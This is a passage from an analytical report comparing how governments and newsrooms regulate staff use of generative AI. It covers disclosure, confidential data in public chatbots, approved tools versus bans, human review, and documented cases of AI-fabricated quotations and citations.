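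Its disclosure rule is more precise than the others. Staff must disclose AI use when the content significantly influences a decision, when somebody could reasonably mistake it for human work, when no subject-matter expert has reviewed it, or when the law or ethics requires it. The third condition ties disclosure to human review, much as the Financial Times does with its labels. This gives staff a reason to get an expert review, which can remove the need to disclose if none of the other conditions applies.

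Cities were also early to write codes. Think Digital's *Generative AI in the Public Sector* (2024), a consultancy's survey of nine public-sector guides, includes San José's guidelines, Boston's "interim" guidelines and the London Office of Technology and Innovation's guide for local authorities. The survey summarises each guide and picks out common elements, but nine hand-picked cases can't show how common any rule is among local governments.

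### How government codes differ from newsroom codes

At the US Department of the Interior, prompts, AI-generated content and the related decision-making may all be subject to requests under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives people access to government records. Canada applies its Access to Information Act to all documentation on AI systems that an institution controls. An outsider could therefore, in principle, find out whether an official followed the code. Newspaper readers can't check a reporter in this way, because a newspaper's prompts are normally private.

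Some AI use may leave no official record. Canada treats most everyday drafting, translation and brainstorming as "transitory", so staff may not need to document it. Interior lets staff use personal accounts, which fits badly with its advice to keep records, because the AI company then holds the conversation under an employee's private login. Canada says staff should register for AI tools with their work email address, partly so that decisions reach the official files.

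Governments also already have a system for deciding what is secret. Many government documents carry sensitivity markings, and officials are assigned to settle doubtful cases, whereas reporters mostly judge for themselves what might expose a source. A government code can therefore match each tool to a level of sensitivity. However, Defense Department officials told GAO that a model could combine unclassified facts from its training data and produce something classified. Marking individual documents would not prevent that.

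Governments also differ from newsrooms in procurement, where they have more say over suppliers' terms. OMB advises agencies to negotiate contracts that prevent suppliers from using government data to train their commercial products without permission. Officials at the General Services Administration, NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs reported delays in getting commercial generative AI because the vetting for FedRAMP authorisation takes time. During such delays, staff have only the public tools, if their agency allows them.

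Agencies can also lose approval to use an AI tool for political reasons. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) found that agencies had listed 25 uses of Anthropic's AI model Claude, mostly at the State Department and the Department of Health and Human Services. The Trump administration then ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's software, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. Newsrooms seldom have to change supplier because of a dispute between the supplier and another organisation.

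### When AI affects a citizen's case

Governments decide whether people get benefits, visas or medical care, so American policy sets separate rules for "high-impact" AI. This is AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or other significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train the operators and, where appropriate, give people a human review and a chance to appeal. An agency must stop using a system that doesn't comply, although the agency's chief AI officer can waive individual requirements. At the Department of Energy, the chief AI officer must approve each high-impact use before it goes ahead.

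These are rules for systems, while AI codes are for staff, but both can apply when an employee uses an ordinary chatbot on somebody's case. For example, a caseworker might have an approved tool summarise a benefits application and then decide the claim. In Canada, a separate directive on automated decisions covers AI that makes or informs an administrative decision. The Government of Canada gives summarising a client's data as an example, since the summary can affect how an officer sees the case. The institution would first have to complete an impact assessment. In the United States, the caseworker could argue that the application was the principal basis for the decision and the summary only a convenience. On that reading, the agency would have no duty to apply the high-impact safeguards.

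The American wording was broader under the Biden administration, when the extra rules covered AI that controlled or significantly influenced an outcome. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found that 175 kept their high-risk status under the new wording, while 32 lost it. For more than half of the 32, the agency's reason was that the AI did not form the principal basis for a decision. So the narrower definition has had some effect, but compliance looks like a bigger problem. More than 85% of the high-impact uses in operation in 2025 lacked some of the required information on how the agency was managing the risks. Some agencies may have safeguards they didn't report, but the public can't tell which.

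Suppliers also restrict how their models are used. The Government of Canada notes that OpenAI's terms prohibit using its models for decisions about matters such as credit, employment, public assistance and asylum, so an official could follow the department's code and still break the supplier's contract.

### Pressure to use more AI

OMB asks agencies for generative AI policies in a document mainly intended to speed up adoption. Agencies must take "a forward-leaning and pro-innovation approach" and remove bureaucratic obstacles. Interior's policy likewise suggests rewards for "responsible risk acceptance that accelerates progress". The department's chief AI officer is both the reviewer of risks and the "lead GenAI advocate". One person can do both jobs, but the combination is awkward for anyone who wants to report that a popular tool is unsafe.

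Britain has a similar mixture. When the Playbook came out, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, called on specialists across the public sector to use AI "at whiplash speed", according to Global Government Forum's *UK government issues AI playbook to repair ‘broken public services’*. The Canadian guide is more cautious. It advises institutions to try low-risk uses before higher-risk ones, and staff to consider whether they need AI at all. It also covers greenhouse gas emissions, water use and the low pay of people who label training data, which the early newsroom codes left out.

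There is a reasonable case for government leaders to encourage AI use. Brookings interviewed current and former technologists from eight agencies, who described a hierarchical, risk-averse culture. Several said that White House directives, under both Biden and Trump, had given them some protection to try things. If a code listed only dangers, cautious managers might take it as a reason to do nothing, or staff might experiment without telling them.

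Problems arise when the push for speed gets more resources than the checks, as at the Pentagon. Its AI strategy of January 2026 gives priority to speed. In October, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* found that the office overseeing responsible use of AI across the department had workforce problems, and that its forum for resolving such issues lacked defined roles and a meeting schedule. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office had filled three of its 10 authorised posts as of February. By then the department was reporting 378 uses of AI.

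### The 2025 review and the problem of keeping up

The fullest account of how American agencies manage generative AI is still GAO's review of July 2025. GAO chose 12 agencies that had publicly reported using generative AI, or working on it, in 2023 or 2024, so its findings don't describe the government as a whole. The 12 include large departments such as Defense, Veterans Affairs and Homeland Security, and smaller bodies such as the National Science Foundation. The figures on use cover only 11 agencies because the Defense Department doesn't have to publish an AI inventory.

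Those 11 agencies reported 571 uses of AI in 2023 and 1,110 in 2024. Generative AI rose from 32 uses to 282, or from about 6% of the total to 25%, and accounted for nearly half of the overall increase. But 159 of the 282 were still being considered, bought or developed, and some others had already ended. GAO also found duplicate entries and empty fields in the inventories, and judged them good enough only for a general overview.

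The figures are also a poor measure of what staff do. An inventory counts uses rather than users, so an assistant open to a whole department can count the same as a pilot with ten people. It leaves out employees who use a free chatbot to polish a letter, which is the kind of behaviour AI codes mostly exist to govern.

Officials at six of the 12 agencies reported difficulty keeping their policies on appropriate use up to date. The six were Commerce, Homeland Security, Energy, the General Services Administration, the National Science Foundation and State. General Services officials said that new technology may outpace their ability to maintain a policy. Energy officials found it hard to write one that fully defined the technology, its capabilities and its limits. Officials at 10 agencies also said that existing federal rules, such as those on privacy, could hinder adoption. All 12 agencies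 reported training staff to protect federal information when using generative AI. These are officials' own accounts, and GAO did not test whether employees knew or followed the policies.

Agencies also have many rules to follow. GAO's *Federal Efforts Guided by Requirements and Advisory Groups* (2025) identified 94 AI-related requirements in federal laws, executive orders and guidance.

GAO's later reports cover related subjects. *Agencies Should Collect and Apply Lessons Learned to Improve Future Procurements* (2026) is about buying AI, and the October report is about the Pentagon. The inventories have kept growing. GovExec counted 3,611 uses for 2025, 105% more than the year before. Brookings has the same 2025 total but puts the growth at 69%, which implies about 2,130 uses in 2024, compared with GovExec's 1,757. When FedScoop asked whether the increase was real or a matter of reporting,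 Valerie Wirtschafter, who analysed the inventory for Brookings, said it was "probably both and also NASA", whose own list had jumped.

The codes written since GAO's review try to avoid going out of date mainly by staying general. Energy's policy names no AI product, and Interior's aims to leave room for "unanticipated changes". Canada's guide is more specific, and so has aged more visibly. The version dated August 2026 still uses ChatGPT-3.5, with training data up to early 2022, to illustrate how a model's knowledge can be out of date. The advice still holds, but readers who notice the old example may wonder whether other parts of the guide also need revising.

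All three codes in the table are largely written for an employee who types a prompt, reads the answer and decides what to do with it. AI agents are harder to cover because they carry out a series of steps on their own, such as searching files, filling in forms and sending messages, and there may be no draft to check until the work is done. Energy's policy doesn't mention agents, and Interior's gives them one sentence in an appendix. Canada has a separate *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, which recommends keeping agents mostly to narrow internal tasks with limited permissions, and having public servants make the final decisions and authorise any action with serious consequences. When an agent takes hundreds of small steps, someone still has to decide which ones are serious enough to need a person's approval.

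## Rules on confidential information and approved tools

### What happens to text in a public chatbot

A public chatbot runs on the computers of the company that owns it, so whatever an employee pastes into it leaves the employer's control. The Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner (OVIC), the privacy regulator for public bodies in the Australian state of Victoria, gives an example in *Use of publicly available Generative AI tools in the Victorian public sector* (2026). In its scenario, a hiring manager pastes the CVs, interview notes and references of five job candidates into a public AI tool and asks for six paragraphs recommending one of them.

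The text goes to the company's servers, which are probably outside Victoria and often in a country without equivalent privacy law. At that point the manager has disclosed the candidates' information, whatever the company does next. The company stores the text, possibly forever, and the employer may have no way to get it back. People at the company may also read it. In the scenario, trainers review the manager's prompt and use it to improve the model.

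Many companies also train later models on what users type. Training adjusts the numbers that make up a model, so the model holds no separate copy of the document that anyone could find and delete. Some tools let users opt out of training and stop the tool recording what they enter. OVIC considers this only a partial remedy, because the text still goes to the company and someone could gain unauthorised access to it.

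In this case, the tool's answer contains opinions about real people. OVIC treats receiving that answer as a new collection of personal information, so the employer also becomes responsible for the information's accuracy.

Users may know little about how AI providers use their prompts. CADE's *Canadian privacy regulators find parts of ChatGPT data practices non-compliant* reports that in 2026 the regulators accepted that OpenAI could use some conversations to improve its models, but found that it had not clearly told users it might review their prompts or train on them. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder* explains that the investigation focused on early versions of ChatGPT, so OpenAI's notices may be clearer now.

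Under an enterprise contract, the text usually still goes to a supplier, but the supplier has agreed to limits on how it uses that text. The contract may forbid training on the customer's data, shorten the storage period or fix the country of storage. The employer also issues the accounts, so it can close them when people leave and, with some products, keep its own record of prompts. These protections depend on the wording of the contract, and even a good contract does not make the answers more accurate.

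### Data classes, approved lists and blocking software

Codes that match tools to classes of information can set very different limits. OVIC expects public bodies to let staff enter only information that is already public or approved for release. Australia's federal government allows more. According to Mallesons' *Not sensitive?*, a law firm's summary of the rules, its staff may put information classed as OFFICIAL, the ordinary level for government business, into public tools if their agency permits it. They may not enter personal information, other people's copyright material, or anything classed as OFFICIAL: Sensitive or above.

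A federal employee in Melbourne may be allowed to paste a routine unpublished memo into ChatGPT, while a state employee in the next building may not be. Both governments know how the tools handle data, but they differ in how much risk they will accept for convenience.

A list of approved tools saves staff from reading suppliers' terms. Australian federal agencies may offer only products hosted by a certified provider, by OpenAI or Anthropic, or by a company that has passed a check for foreign ownership and influence. According to APS AI Tracker's *Department of Social Services*, the department names four tools, including the transcription service Otter. OVIC's list of public tools, which staff must not use for unpublished material, includes the free version of Otter. A list of approved tools therefore has to specify the version and account as well as the brand. Otherwise an employee could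 see a familiar name, sign up privately and unknowingly break the rule.

Software can enforce some of these rules. An employer can block an AI tool's website on its network, though employees can still reach it on a personal phone. It can also show a warning before the tool opens, known as a splash screen, or allow typing but prevent file uploads. Data loss prevention software scans outgoing text and files for signs of sensitive content, such as a security marking or an identity number, and then warns the user, alerts the security team or stops the transfer. It works best on documents with recognisable markings and may miss a confidential plan that an employee describes in their own words.

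### The child protection case in Victoria

The best-documented failure is a case from Victoria's Department of Families, Fairness and Housing, described in OVIC's *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024). In or around September 2023, a child protection worker used ChatGPT to help write a report for the Children's Court, which had to decide whether a young child needed protection. The child's parents faced charges over sexual offences, though not against the child.

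The report recorded that the father had used a doll for sexual purposes, but later cited the same doll as a strength of the family because the parents had provided "age-appropriate toys". The worker's manager signed off the report. About a week later, on the day of another hearing, a lawyer for the department noticed the strange language and weak risk assessment and suspected that ChatGPT had been used. The department replaced the report, told the people affected and, in December, notified OVIC. The errors did not change any decision about the child.

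The worker admitted using ChatGPT to save time and make the writing look more professional, but denied entering personal information. Nobody could check this directly, because the employer's logs show only that somebody visited the site, although users can see their own prompt history. OVIC concluded on the balance of probabilities that the worker had entered names and other details. Colleagues said the worker had used clients' names when showing them the tool, and the passages that looked AI-written were full of names. Somebody trying to save time was also unlikely to have removed every identifying detail and put it all back afterwards.

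When the worker wrote the report, the department had a general policy on acceptable use of technology, online courses on privacy and security, and a code of conduct, but no AI code. It had held three sessions in May 2023, for managers and leaders only, that mentioned the risks of generative AI. The worker breached several parts of the technology policy. The department published its AI code on 25 October 2023.

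There is limited evidence of how the new code worked. It warned staff to assume that anything they typed into a public tool could become public, and it ruled out child protection queries. But it also asked them to weigh the benefits and risks for themselves, which OVIC thought weakened the prohibitions. It had no real-life examples. The department promoted the code in newsletters and emails. Two lunchtime talks on AI drew 550 and 500 people, but they were mostly about phishing and hackers.

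The logs for July to December 2023 showed that nearly 900 of about 7,000 employees, almost 13%, had opened the ChatGPT website on a department device. Many of them may have done nothing wrong, and the figure leaves out people who used their own phones. It also covers months before and after the code came out, so it can't show whether the code reduced use. In April 2024, the chief information officer emailed the employees who had visited the site to remind them of the rules and ask for examples of "constructive and safe use", and ten replied.

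The department also reviewed all 796 cases that the worker's unit had handled within a year, and found signs of ChatGPT in 100. The signs included American spelling, overly sophisticated language and glowing descriptions of families. These are weak clues, because the unit's ordinary casework also had problems and reviewers sometimes disagreed about whether ChatGPT or poor practice was to blame. The true number could be well above or below 100. The department judged that none of the other documents distorted the risk to a child as badly as the court report, and OVIC agreed after seeing nine of them.

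In September 2024, OVIC issued a compliance notice, which is a legal order, with six requirements:

- tell child protection staff not to use web-based generative AI text tools for work
- block 15 named tools, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grammarly
- keep scanning for similar new tools
- prevent these staff from using Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software
- notify OVIC as it carried out each measure
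- send four reports on how well the measures were working.

The blocks had to run from 5 November 2024 to 5 November 2026. OVIC said that in child protection the risks were "too great to be managed by policy and guidance alone". The blocks covered Microsoft 365 Copilot, although an employer can run it inside its own secure system, which deals with much of the confidentiality problem. The department's secretary accepted that even a secure, approved tool can damage the quality of information if staff don't check its output properly.

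The department accepted that it had breached two privacy principles, but called the case "an isolated incident" and said that use of generative AI was "not prolific". It also argued that nobody could confirm that the worker had entered personal information, which is strictly true. Its claim that such use was rare is harder to accept, given 900 visitors and 100 suspect cases.

In February 2024, OVIC's general guidance covered only ChatGPT. OVIC extended it to all public tools in March 2025 and clarified in June 2026 what it expects when public bodies use generative AI in decision-making. OVIC's 2026 *Question on notice*, a set of written answers to a parliamentary committee, says that other organisations have reported staff entering personal information into public tools, but gives no number. It also describes the child protection case but includes no results from the department's monitoring,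 so it does not show whether the blocks worked. The period for which OVIC required the blocks has now ended.

### Protecting sources in newsrooms

Just over half of the early newsroom codes mention protecting sources. In the Victorian case, the worker claimed to have made the material safe by removing names. OVIC replied that information is still personal if somebody can reasonably work out who it is about, perhaps by combining it with other information.

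A reporter's notes have the same weakness. Suppose a nurse talks in confidence about deaths on a hospital ward, and the reporter deletes her name before asking a chatbot to summarise the interview. The notes may still contain the ward, her job and the date she complained to her manager, and a few people at the hospital could identify her from these details. A transcription service also receives her voice, and the AI company, unlike the reporter, has not promised her confidentiality.

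Data loss prevention tools also help newsrooms less than they help government departments. A reporter's notes have no security markings, so the tools can detect little unless the newsroom gives them the names of its sources, which would create a new risk. Newsrooms therefore depend more on an approved transcription tool, or on software that runs entirely on the reporter's own computer.

### An exception at the US cybersecurity agency

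In January 2026, a case emerged at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American government networks. CISA's parent, the Department of Homeland Security, was blocking ChatGPT for staff when Madhu Gottumukkala joined CISA as acting director in May 2025. He asked for special access soon after arriving, according to Mediaite's *Trump’s Cyber Chief Uploaded Sensitive Files To ChatGPT*.

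Four department officials told Politico that Trump's acting cyber chief put sensitive contracting documents into the public version of ChatGPT that summer, setting off several automated security warnings (*Trump's acting cyber chief uploaded sensitive files*, 2026). None of the documents was classified, but some were marked "for official use only", the Indian broadcaster Public TV reports.

The accounts differ on dates. CISA told reporters that Gottumukkala last used ChatGPT in mid-July 2025 under an authorised temporary exception, according to IBTimes UK's *Cyber Chief Madhu Gottumukkala Caught in ChatGPT Scandal*, but the officials said the warnings came in August. Both could be right if the monitoring system detected the uploads late.

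Grassley (2026), who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to Gottumukkala to ask for a list of the documents, the reasons for the exception and any guidance on its limits. He also asked whether anybody had contacted OpenAI about removing the files.

CISA had much better monitoring than the Victorian department, which could see visits but not uploads. But from the officials' account, CISA's software seems to have recorded the uploads without preventing them. The block also had an exception for somebody whose job gave him access to sensitive documents. An employer may have good reasons to let a few people test a public tool, but it could still disable file uploads for them.

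### How many employees say they break the rules

Employers are a poor source of information on unapproved use. In security returns that Victorian public bodies submitted in 2024, 48% said they were not using generative AI, 20% said they were, 26% planned to and 5% were unsure. Like the American inventories, these returns can miss staff who use a chatbot on their own initiative. The state government had already told OVIC that organisations generally knew about their AI projects but knew much less about how individual employees used AI.

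For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, a study for the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025 (Melbourne Business School, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, 2025). The findings on work come from a smaller group of more than 32,000 workers. Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events* reports that 58% of employees intentionally used AI at work and that almost half admitted to using it inappropriately.

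"Inappropriately" is vague, and reports of the study interpret it differently. The news site TechInformed describes the behaviour as breaching company policy, including by uploading sensitive information to public tools. HR Grapevine's *Just how widespread is covert AI usage at work?* (2025) reports that 57% of employees conceal how they use AI, and that many pass off AI-generated content as their own. Concealment is a separate problem from leaking, since a worker who hides that a chatbot polished an email may have revealed nothing confidential, and may not have broken any rule if the employer has no code.

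The 57% probably refers to employees who use AI, not to all employees. Only 58% of employees used AI at work intentionally, so if 57% of all employees were hiding their use, that would be nearly every user. If the figures refer to AI users, the shares of all employees are smaller but still large, at about 33% for the 57% figure and a little over a quarter for "almost half".

Self-reports can also mislead, because some people won't admit to breaking rules, even in a survey, and others may confess to breaking a rule that they have misunderstood or that doesn't exist. Yes-or-no answers also don't distinguish someone who slipped once from someone who pastes in client files every week. KPMG advises companies on AI, so it benefits if employers worry about how staff use it, although that doesn't show that the figures are wrong. The survey is good evidence that unapproved use is common, but not of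 how much confidential material leaks.

### Bans compared with approved tools

An employer that discovers unapproved use can block public tools, offer staff an approved one, or do both. Mallesons argues that when Australian agencies restricted access, staff still wanted the tools and were likely to use them without training or safeguards. The firm offers no data, but the argument is plausible. The Victorian worker wanted to finish reports faster and make them read better, and blocking a website would not have reduced the paperwork. An approved tool would at least have given the worker a permitted way to get the same help.

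A little evidence suggests that people use whatever is already on their computers. In the 2024 returns from Victorian public bodies, Microsoft Copilot was the most used generative AI tool, ahead of ChatGPT. OVIC suggested that this might be because Microsoft had added Copilot automatically for many of its customers. But the returns don't show that Copilot replaced ChatGPT, because some staff may have started using both. OVIC planned to ask the same questions in 2026, which would show how use has changed but not why.

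An approved tool could even increase unapproved use, because employees who get used to AI at work may turn to a public chatbot when the official one is slower or refuses a request. This probably depends on how good the approved tool is, and governments in particular can take a long time to clear new products.

Bans are hard to assess because once an employer blocks ChatGPT, its logs, the usual measure of use, will record hardly any visits, even if all staff have switched to their phones. The Victorian department could report to OVIC that its blocks were working technically without knowing whether child protection workers had stopped using chatbots.

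A fair test would introduce an approved tool in some randomly chosen teams before others, and block public tools for some teams in each group. Researchers would then compare the number of leaks and anonymous survey answers about AI use on any device. Neither the Victorian investigation nor the CISA case includes such a comparison, so they are weak evidence on whether an approved tool works better than a ban.

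Employers can set different policies for different staff. OVIC's notice applied only to child protection staff. The department's other employees still had the AI code, and the department had begun to monitor its logs and send automatic reminders of the rules to people who opened AI tools. Blocking makes most sense for work like child protection, where one mistake can do lasting harm and the time saved is small by comparison. For ordinary office work, an approved tool is probably better, because staff who can draft a routine letter in a secure tool have less reason to paste it into a public one.

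## Rules that require a person to check AI output

Even an approved tool that keeps an interview transcript confidential can invent a quotation from it. Most codes therefore also require human review, in which a person checks AI output before anyone uses or publishes it. In the 2023 sample of newsroom codes, 44 of 52 had such a rule.

### Checking each text or checking the system

Most of those codes require a person to check every text. One newsroom leader told the Columbia Journalism Review that reporters should edit even the headlines and image descriptions that AI suggests.

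Some codes allow exceptions. *Guide for brug af kunstig intelligens på Altingets og Mandag Morgens redaktioner* (2023) allows the two Danish political outlets to automatically publish graphics and short factual articles without anyone checking each one. These must be based on data, such as election results and population figures, that software gathers from reliable sources. Editors must make sure beforehand that the source and the set-up are sound.

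Testing the system instead of checking each text is reasonable for software that copies a vote count into a fixed sentence, because if it works for one constituency, it will probably work for the others. Generative AI is less predictable. The same instruction can produce a correct answer one day and an invented one the next, so testing the system is still useful but can't replace checking the text.

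Sometimes nobody checks AI output before it is published. Politico sold subscribers AI-built policy reports with no editorial review, according to United Campus Workers of Georgia's *Journalists Shut Down AI Slop at POLITICO*. In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times printed a summer reading list that included books that don't exist. A freelancer had made it with AI for King Features, which supplies ready-made content to newspapers, and no Sun-Times editor had looked at it. Tobitt (2026) reports in *AI in journalism*, a running list of such cases for the trade publication Press Gazette, that the paper then extended its editorial standards to content it buys in.

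### What a proper check involves

Reading a text for sense catches some mistakes. In May 2026 the Telegraph published a story about Donald Trump and Xi Jinping that apparently still contained a chatbot's offer of two extra subheadings to keep up the "authoritative, broadsheet pace". Two months later Marie Claire Australia left a chatbot's comment on its own wording in an article about a film. Its publisher said the reporter had used AI in line with company policy. It seems nobody read the final version of either article carefully.

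But many errors are not obvious from reading the text. Berlingske, a Danish daily, used AI for part of an article on a report by the country's economic advisers about protecting drinking water. The article quoted the advisers as saying that water treatment would have to become very cheap before it was preferable to a ban. B.T.'s *Berlingske-ansat vender tilbage til arbejde efter opdigtede citater* (2026) prints the real sentence, in which the advisers added that both estimates were uncertain. The false quotation reads more smoothly, and a checker would notice the missing caveat only by comparing it with the report.

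To check AI output properly, a reviewer has to go back to the sources. This means comparing each quotation word for word with the original, confirming that each named person exists and said what the text attributes to them, and looking up each reference. Checking a picture also requires the original. The Norwegian local paper Smaalenenes Avis, for example, used AI to correct the red tint in a photograph of two politicians and published it with their faces altered.

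Searching the web is a poor substitute for checking the original source. What's New in Publishing's *The Risk of AI* describes an AI-assisted story in The Economic Times with an invented quotation from the disinformation researcher Nina Jankowicz. Other sites copied it, and versions of it later appeared in chatbots' answers. A reporter who searched for the quotation might have found several copies and taken them for confirmation.

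Checking facts doesn't catch copied wording. The New York Times found that a freelancer's book review contained material from an earlier review in The Guardian, which an AI tool had inserted into his draft. To find the copied material, he would have needed to compare his draft with other reviews, not just with the novel.

### What checking costs

All this takes time, which is awkward because most people use AI to save time. If T is the time a task takes without AI, g the time spent instructing the tool, c the time spent checking and r the time spent correcting errors, then

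time saved = T − (g + c + r)

In a hypothetical example, a reporter needs 60 minutes to read a long report and 20 minutes to summarise it. A chatbot summarises it in two minutes, making ten factual claims. If the reporter needs three minutes to check each claim against the report and all ten are right, the chatbot saves 80 − (2 + 30), or 48 minutes. But this check won't show whether the chatbot left out something important. To find that out, the reporter has to read the report, which reduces the saving to 80 − (2 + 60), or 18 minutes.

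Skipping the check saves 78 minutes, and on most days nothing goes wrong. The reporter benefits immediately, while the harm from an error comes later and falls partly on the newspaper, its readers and the person misquoted.

Checking AI output can take more time than the AI saves. Danish hospitals introduced AI-written clinical notes to reduce doctors' workload, but doctors spend hours correcting the errors, according to the University of Copenhagen. If a code requires thorough checks but staff get no time for them, each employee has to decide how much checking is enough.

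### Summaries mistaken for quotations

In February 2026 the American technology site Ars Technica retracted an article that contained invented quotations attributed to Scott Shambaugh, a software engineer. The article was partly about an AI-generated article, as 404 Media reported in *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*. The reporter, Benj Edwards, covered AI for the site.

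In the account Tobitt quotes, Edwards says he wanted help pulling exact passages from Shambaugh's blog post into his notes. An experimental tool wouldn't process the post because it described harassment, so he pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why. He ended up with a paraphrase in his notes, took it for Shambaugh's own words, and didn't compare it with the post. He was also unwell at the time.

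The New York Times made a similar mistake two months later. In an article of 14 April, its Canada bureau chief quoted Pierre Poilievre, the Conservative leader, as calling politicians who had switched parties "turncoats". AI had summarised his views and presented the summary as a quotation. Unpublished's *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting* reports that a reader pointed out the error on Bluesky the next day. By then the quotation had also appeared in print, and the Times did not correct it until 1 May, according to Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*.

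The error changed the substance of Poilievre's position as well as his wording. In the false quotation, he demanded that the politicians resign that night and stand in by-elections, whereas in the real speech he wanted voters to be able to petition to remove them.

Peter Vandermeersch, a former editor of the Dutch newspaper NRC, ran the Irish arm of the publisher Mediahuis, which then made him its fellow for "Journalism and Society". He used several AI tools to summarise reports for his newsletter and wrote from the summaries. Menno van den Bos, a Dutch journalist, found quotations he couldn't verify in 15 of the 53 posts. Vandermeersch had noticed late in 2025 that two posts contained AI-generated quotations but hadn't corrected them.

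Vandermeersch later explained that he should have presented the words as paraphrases. CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026), whose author was one of the people misquoted, rejects this explanation. He had attributed quotations to eight people from a CJR project, but none of the quotations appeared in it, so there was nothing to paraphrase. The objection is a good one, because removing the quotation marks would have fixed an inaccurate quotation from a real interview, but not these.

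A reporter who knows that AI invents facts may check names and dates but accept a quotation unchecked because it sounds like the person and fits the story. Readers expect quotation marks to contain someone's exact words, but a chatbot can put them around a sentence it has just written.

### The wrong tool and the missing article

In May 2025 the Danish newspaper Politiken published a fact box about an author with mistakes about his prizes and books. Politiken had a tool for making fact boxes from its own archive, but somebody had used an open AI tool instead, and nobody checked the result. The correction published with the online article linked the errors to tests of new tools based on the archive, but the editor-in-chief said that the fact-box tool wasn't involved.

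The archive tool would probably have been safer, as the editor's version suggests. But Berlingske's journalist used an internal tool a year later and the result was worse, as Aarli-Grøndalen (2026) reports in *Berlingske-journalist suspendert etter funn av oppdiktede sitater*. The tool was meant to summarise expert quotations from an earlier Berlingske article, but that article never went into it, and it made up experts and quotations instead. A journalist at the newspaper Information looked for the three professors in the story and couldn't find two of them. The third was real but worked at a different university and had never spoken to Berlingske.

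Even an approved tool may produce a confident answer when the document it needs is missing.

The table gives the rule at each outlet, the missing check and what happened to the rules afterwards.

| Case | Rule in force | What nobody did | Reported change to the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ars Technica, February 2026 | No AI-generated material unless labelled and shown as a demonstration | Compare the quotations with the blog post | Ban on using AI to generate, extract or summarise material attributed to a named source |
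| Vandermeersch at Mediahuis, March 2026 | "Diligence, human oversight and transparency" | Look for the quotations in the reports | None |
| New York Times, April 2026 | Reporters should check what AI tools return, according to the editors' note | Compare the quotation with the speech | None for staff; a reminder to freelancers |
| Politiken, May 2025 | A person must check and approve AI output | Use the archive tool; check the facts | Review of the code |
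| Berlingske, May 2026 | AI may not write articles; a journalist must process its output | Open the earlier article; contact the experts | None |

Ars Technica's old rule covered what the site published, but Edwards was using AI to prepare notes and didn't intend to publish anything it wrote. Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026) says that following the rule was "not optional", but the rule did little to stop Edwards, who didn't realise he was breaking it.

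The new rule applies earlier, while the reporter is gathering material. Anything attributed to a named source must come from the reporter's own work with interviews, transcripts, published statements or documents. The rule covers paraphrases and descriptions of a person's views as well as direct quotations, so Vandermeersch's defence wouldn't work.

Ars Technica's rule limits a useful application of AI, which can quickly find a remark in a three-hour transcript that would be tedious to search by hand. If a tool points to a passage and the reporter then reads it and copies it from the transcript, the quotation comes from direct engagement with the source, but AI has arguably also "extracted" it. The site would do well to say whether this is allowed, because reporters will want to work this way and it is much safer than what Edwards did.

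The New York Times responded less directly, by sending its freelancers a reminder of their AI rules in May. Pugliese reproduces the reminder in *NYT just sent a memo to all freelancers on use of A.I*. But the person who used the false quotation was a staff bureau chief, and staff have separate rules. The Times may have tightened those privately, though it gave CJR no further comment.

Berlingske already had two clear rules, and its editor-in-chief said the journalist had plainly followed neither. New wording would have added little there unless it told journalists how to check AI output.

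### Reports written for governments

The best-documented government case involves a supplier, the consultancy Deloitte. In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired it to review the computer system that applies obligations to people on welfare. The report, dated 4 July 2025, cited academic work that didn't seem to exist. An academic noticed and contacted the Australian Financial Review, whose reporter asked DEWR and Deloitte about it.

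In a letter to the Department of Finance, Deloitte (2025) said that DEWR had assessed and approved a ChatGPT-based tool to help analyse the system's computer code. At the end of the project, Deloitte staff also used the firm's own AI platform and ChatGPT for two publishing tasks, which were to shorten a summary of a court case and to "complete and format citations" from a list of sources.

The staff had asked the AI tools to complete the citations as well as format the footnotes. Formatting seems safe, but a language model asked to complete a reference can invent a plausible title or page number. Checking would have meant looking up each publication in a library catalogue, which is tedious but not difficult.

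Deloitte told the Department of Finance that the whole team had been trained in generative AI, including in reviewing all output against source materials. It also said that staff had reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others. Six weeks later, in a letter of apology to DEWR, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

These two statements are hard to reconcile. The process needs to change if staff followed it and still missed the errors, but if they didn't follow it, Deloitte needs better supervision and perhaps more time at the end of a project. Neither letter shows which happened.

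DEWR published a corrected version on 3 October 2025 that removed more than a dozen of the errors, Region reported. A spokesperson told Accounting Times that the recommendations had not changed. DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) states that the department had to replace this version too, on 3 February 2026, but not what the second round of corrections involved, so AI may not have caused those errors. Still, Deloitte had gone through the report specifically to look for mistakes before the first corrected version came out.

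In the Victorian child protection case, the manager who approved the court report could have found the error without checking any other source, because the report contradicted itself about the doll.

Quotations made up by AI can also end up in politicians' speeches. In August 2025 Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, apologised for using a quotation invented by ChatGPT in a speech, according to the OECD's *Swedish Deputy PM Uses AI-Fabricated Quote in Speech, Issues Public Apology* (2025). Such an error is harder to correct in a speech than in a newspaper article because the audience has already heard it.

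### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is people's tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of looking for evidence themselves. It leads them to act on wrong output, as when a reporter publishes a quotation the AI invented, or to overlook something the machine didn't mention, such as a caveat left out of a summary.

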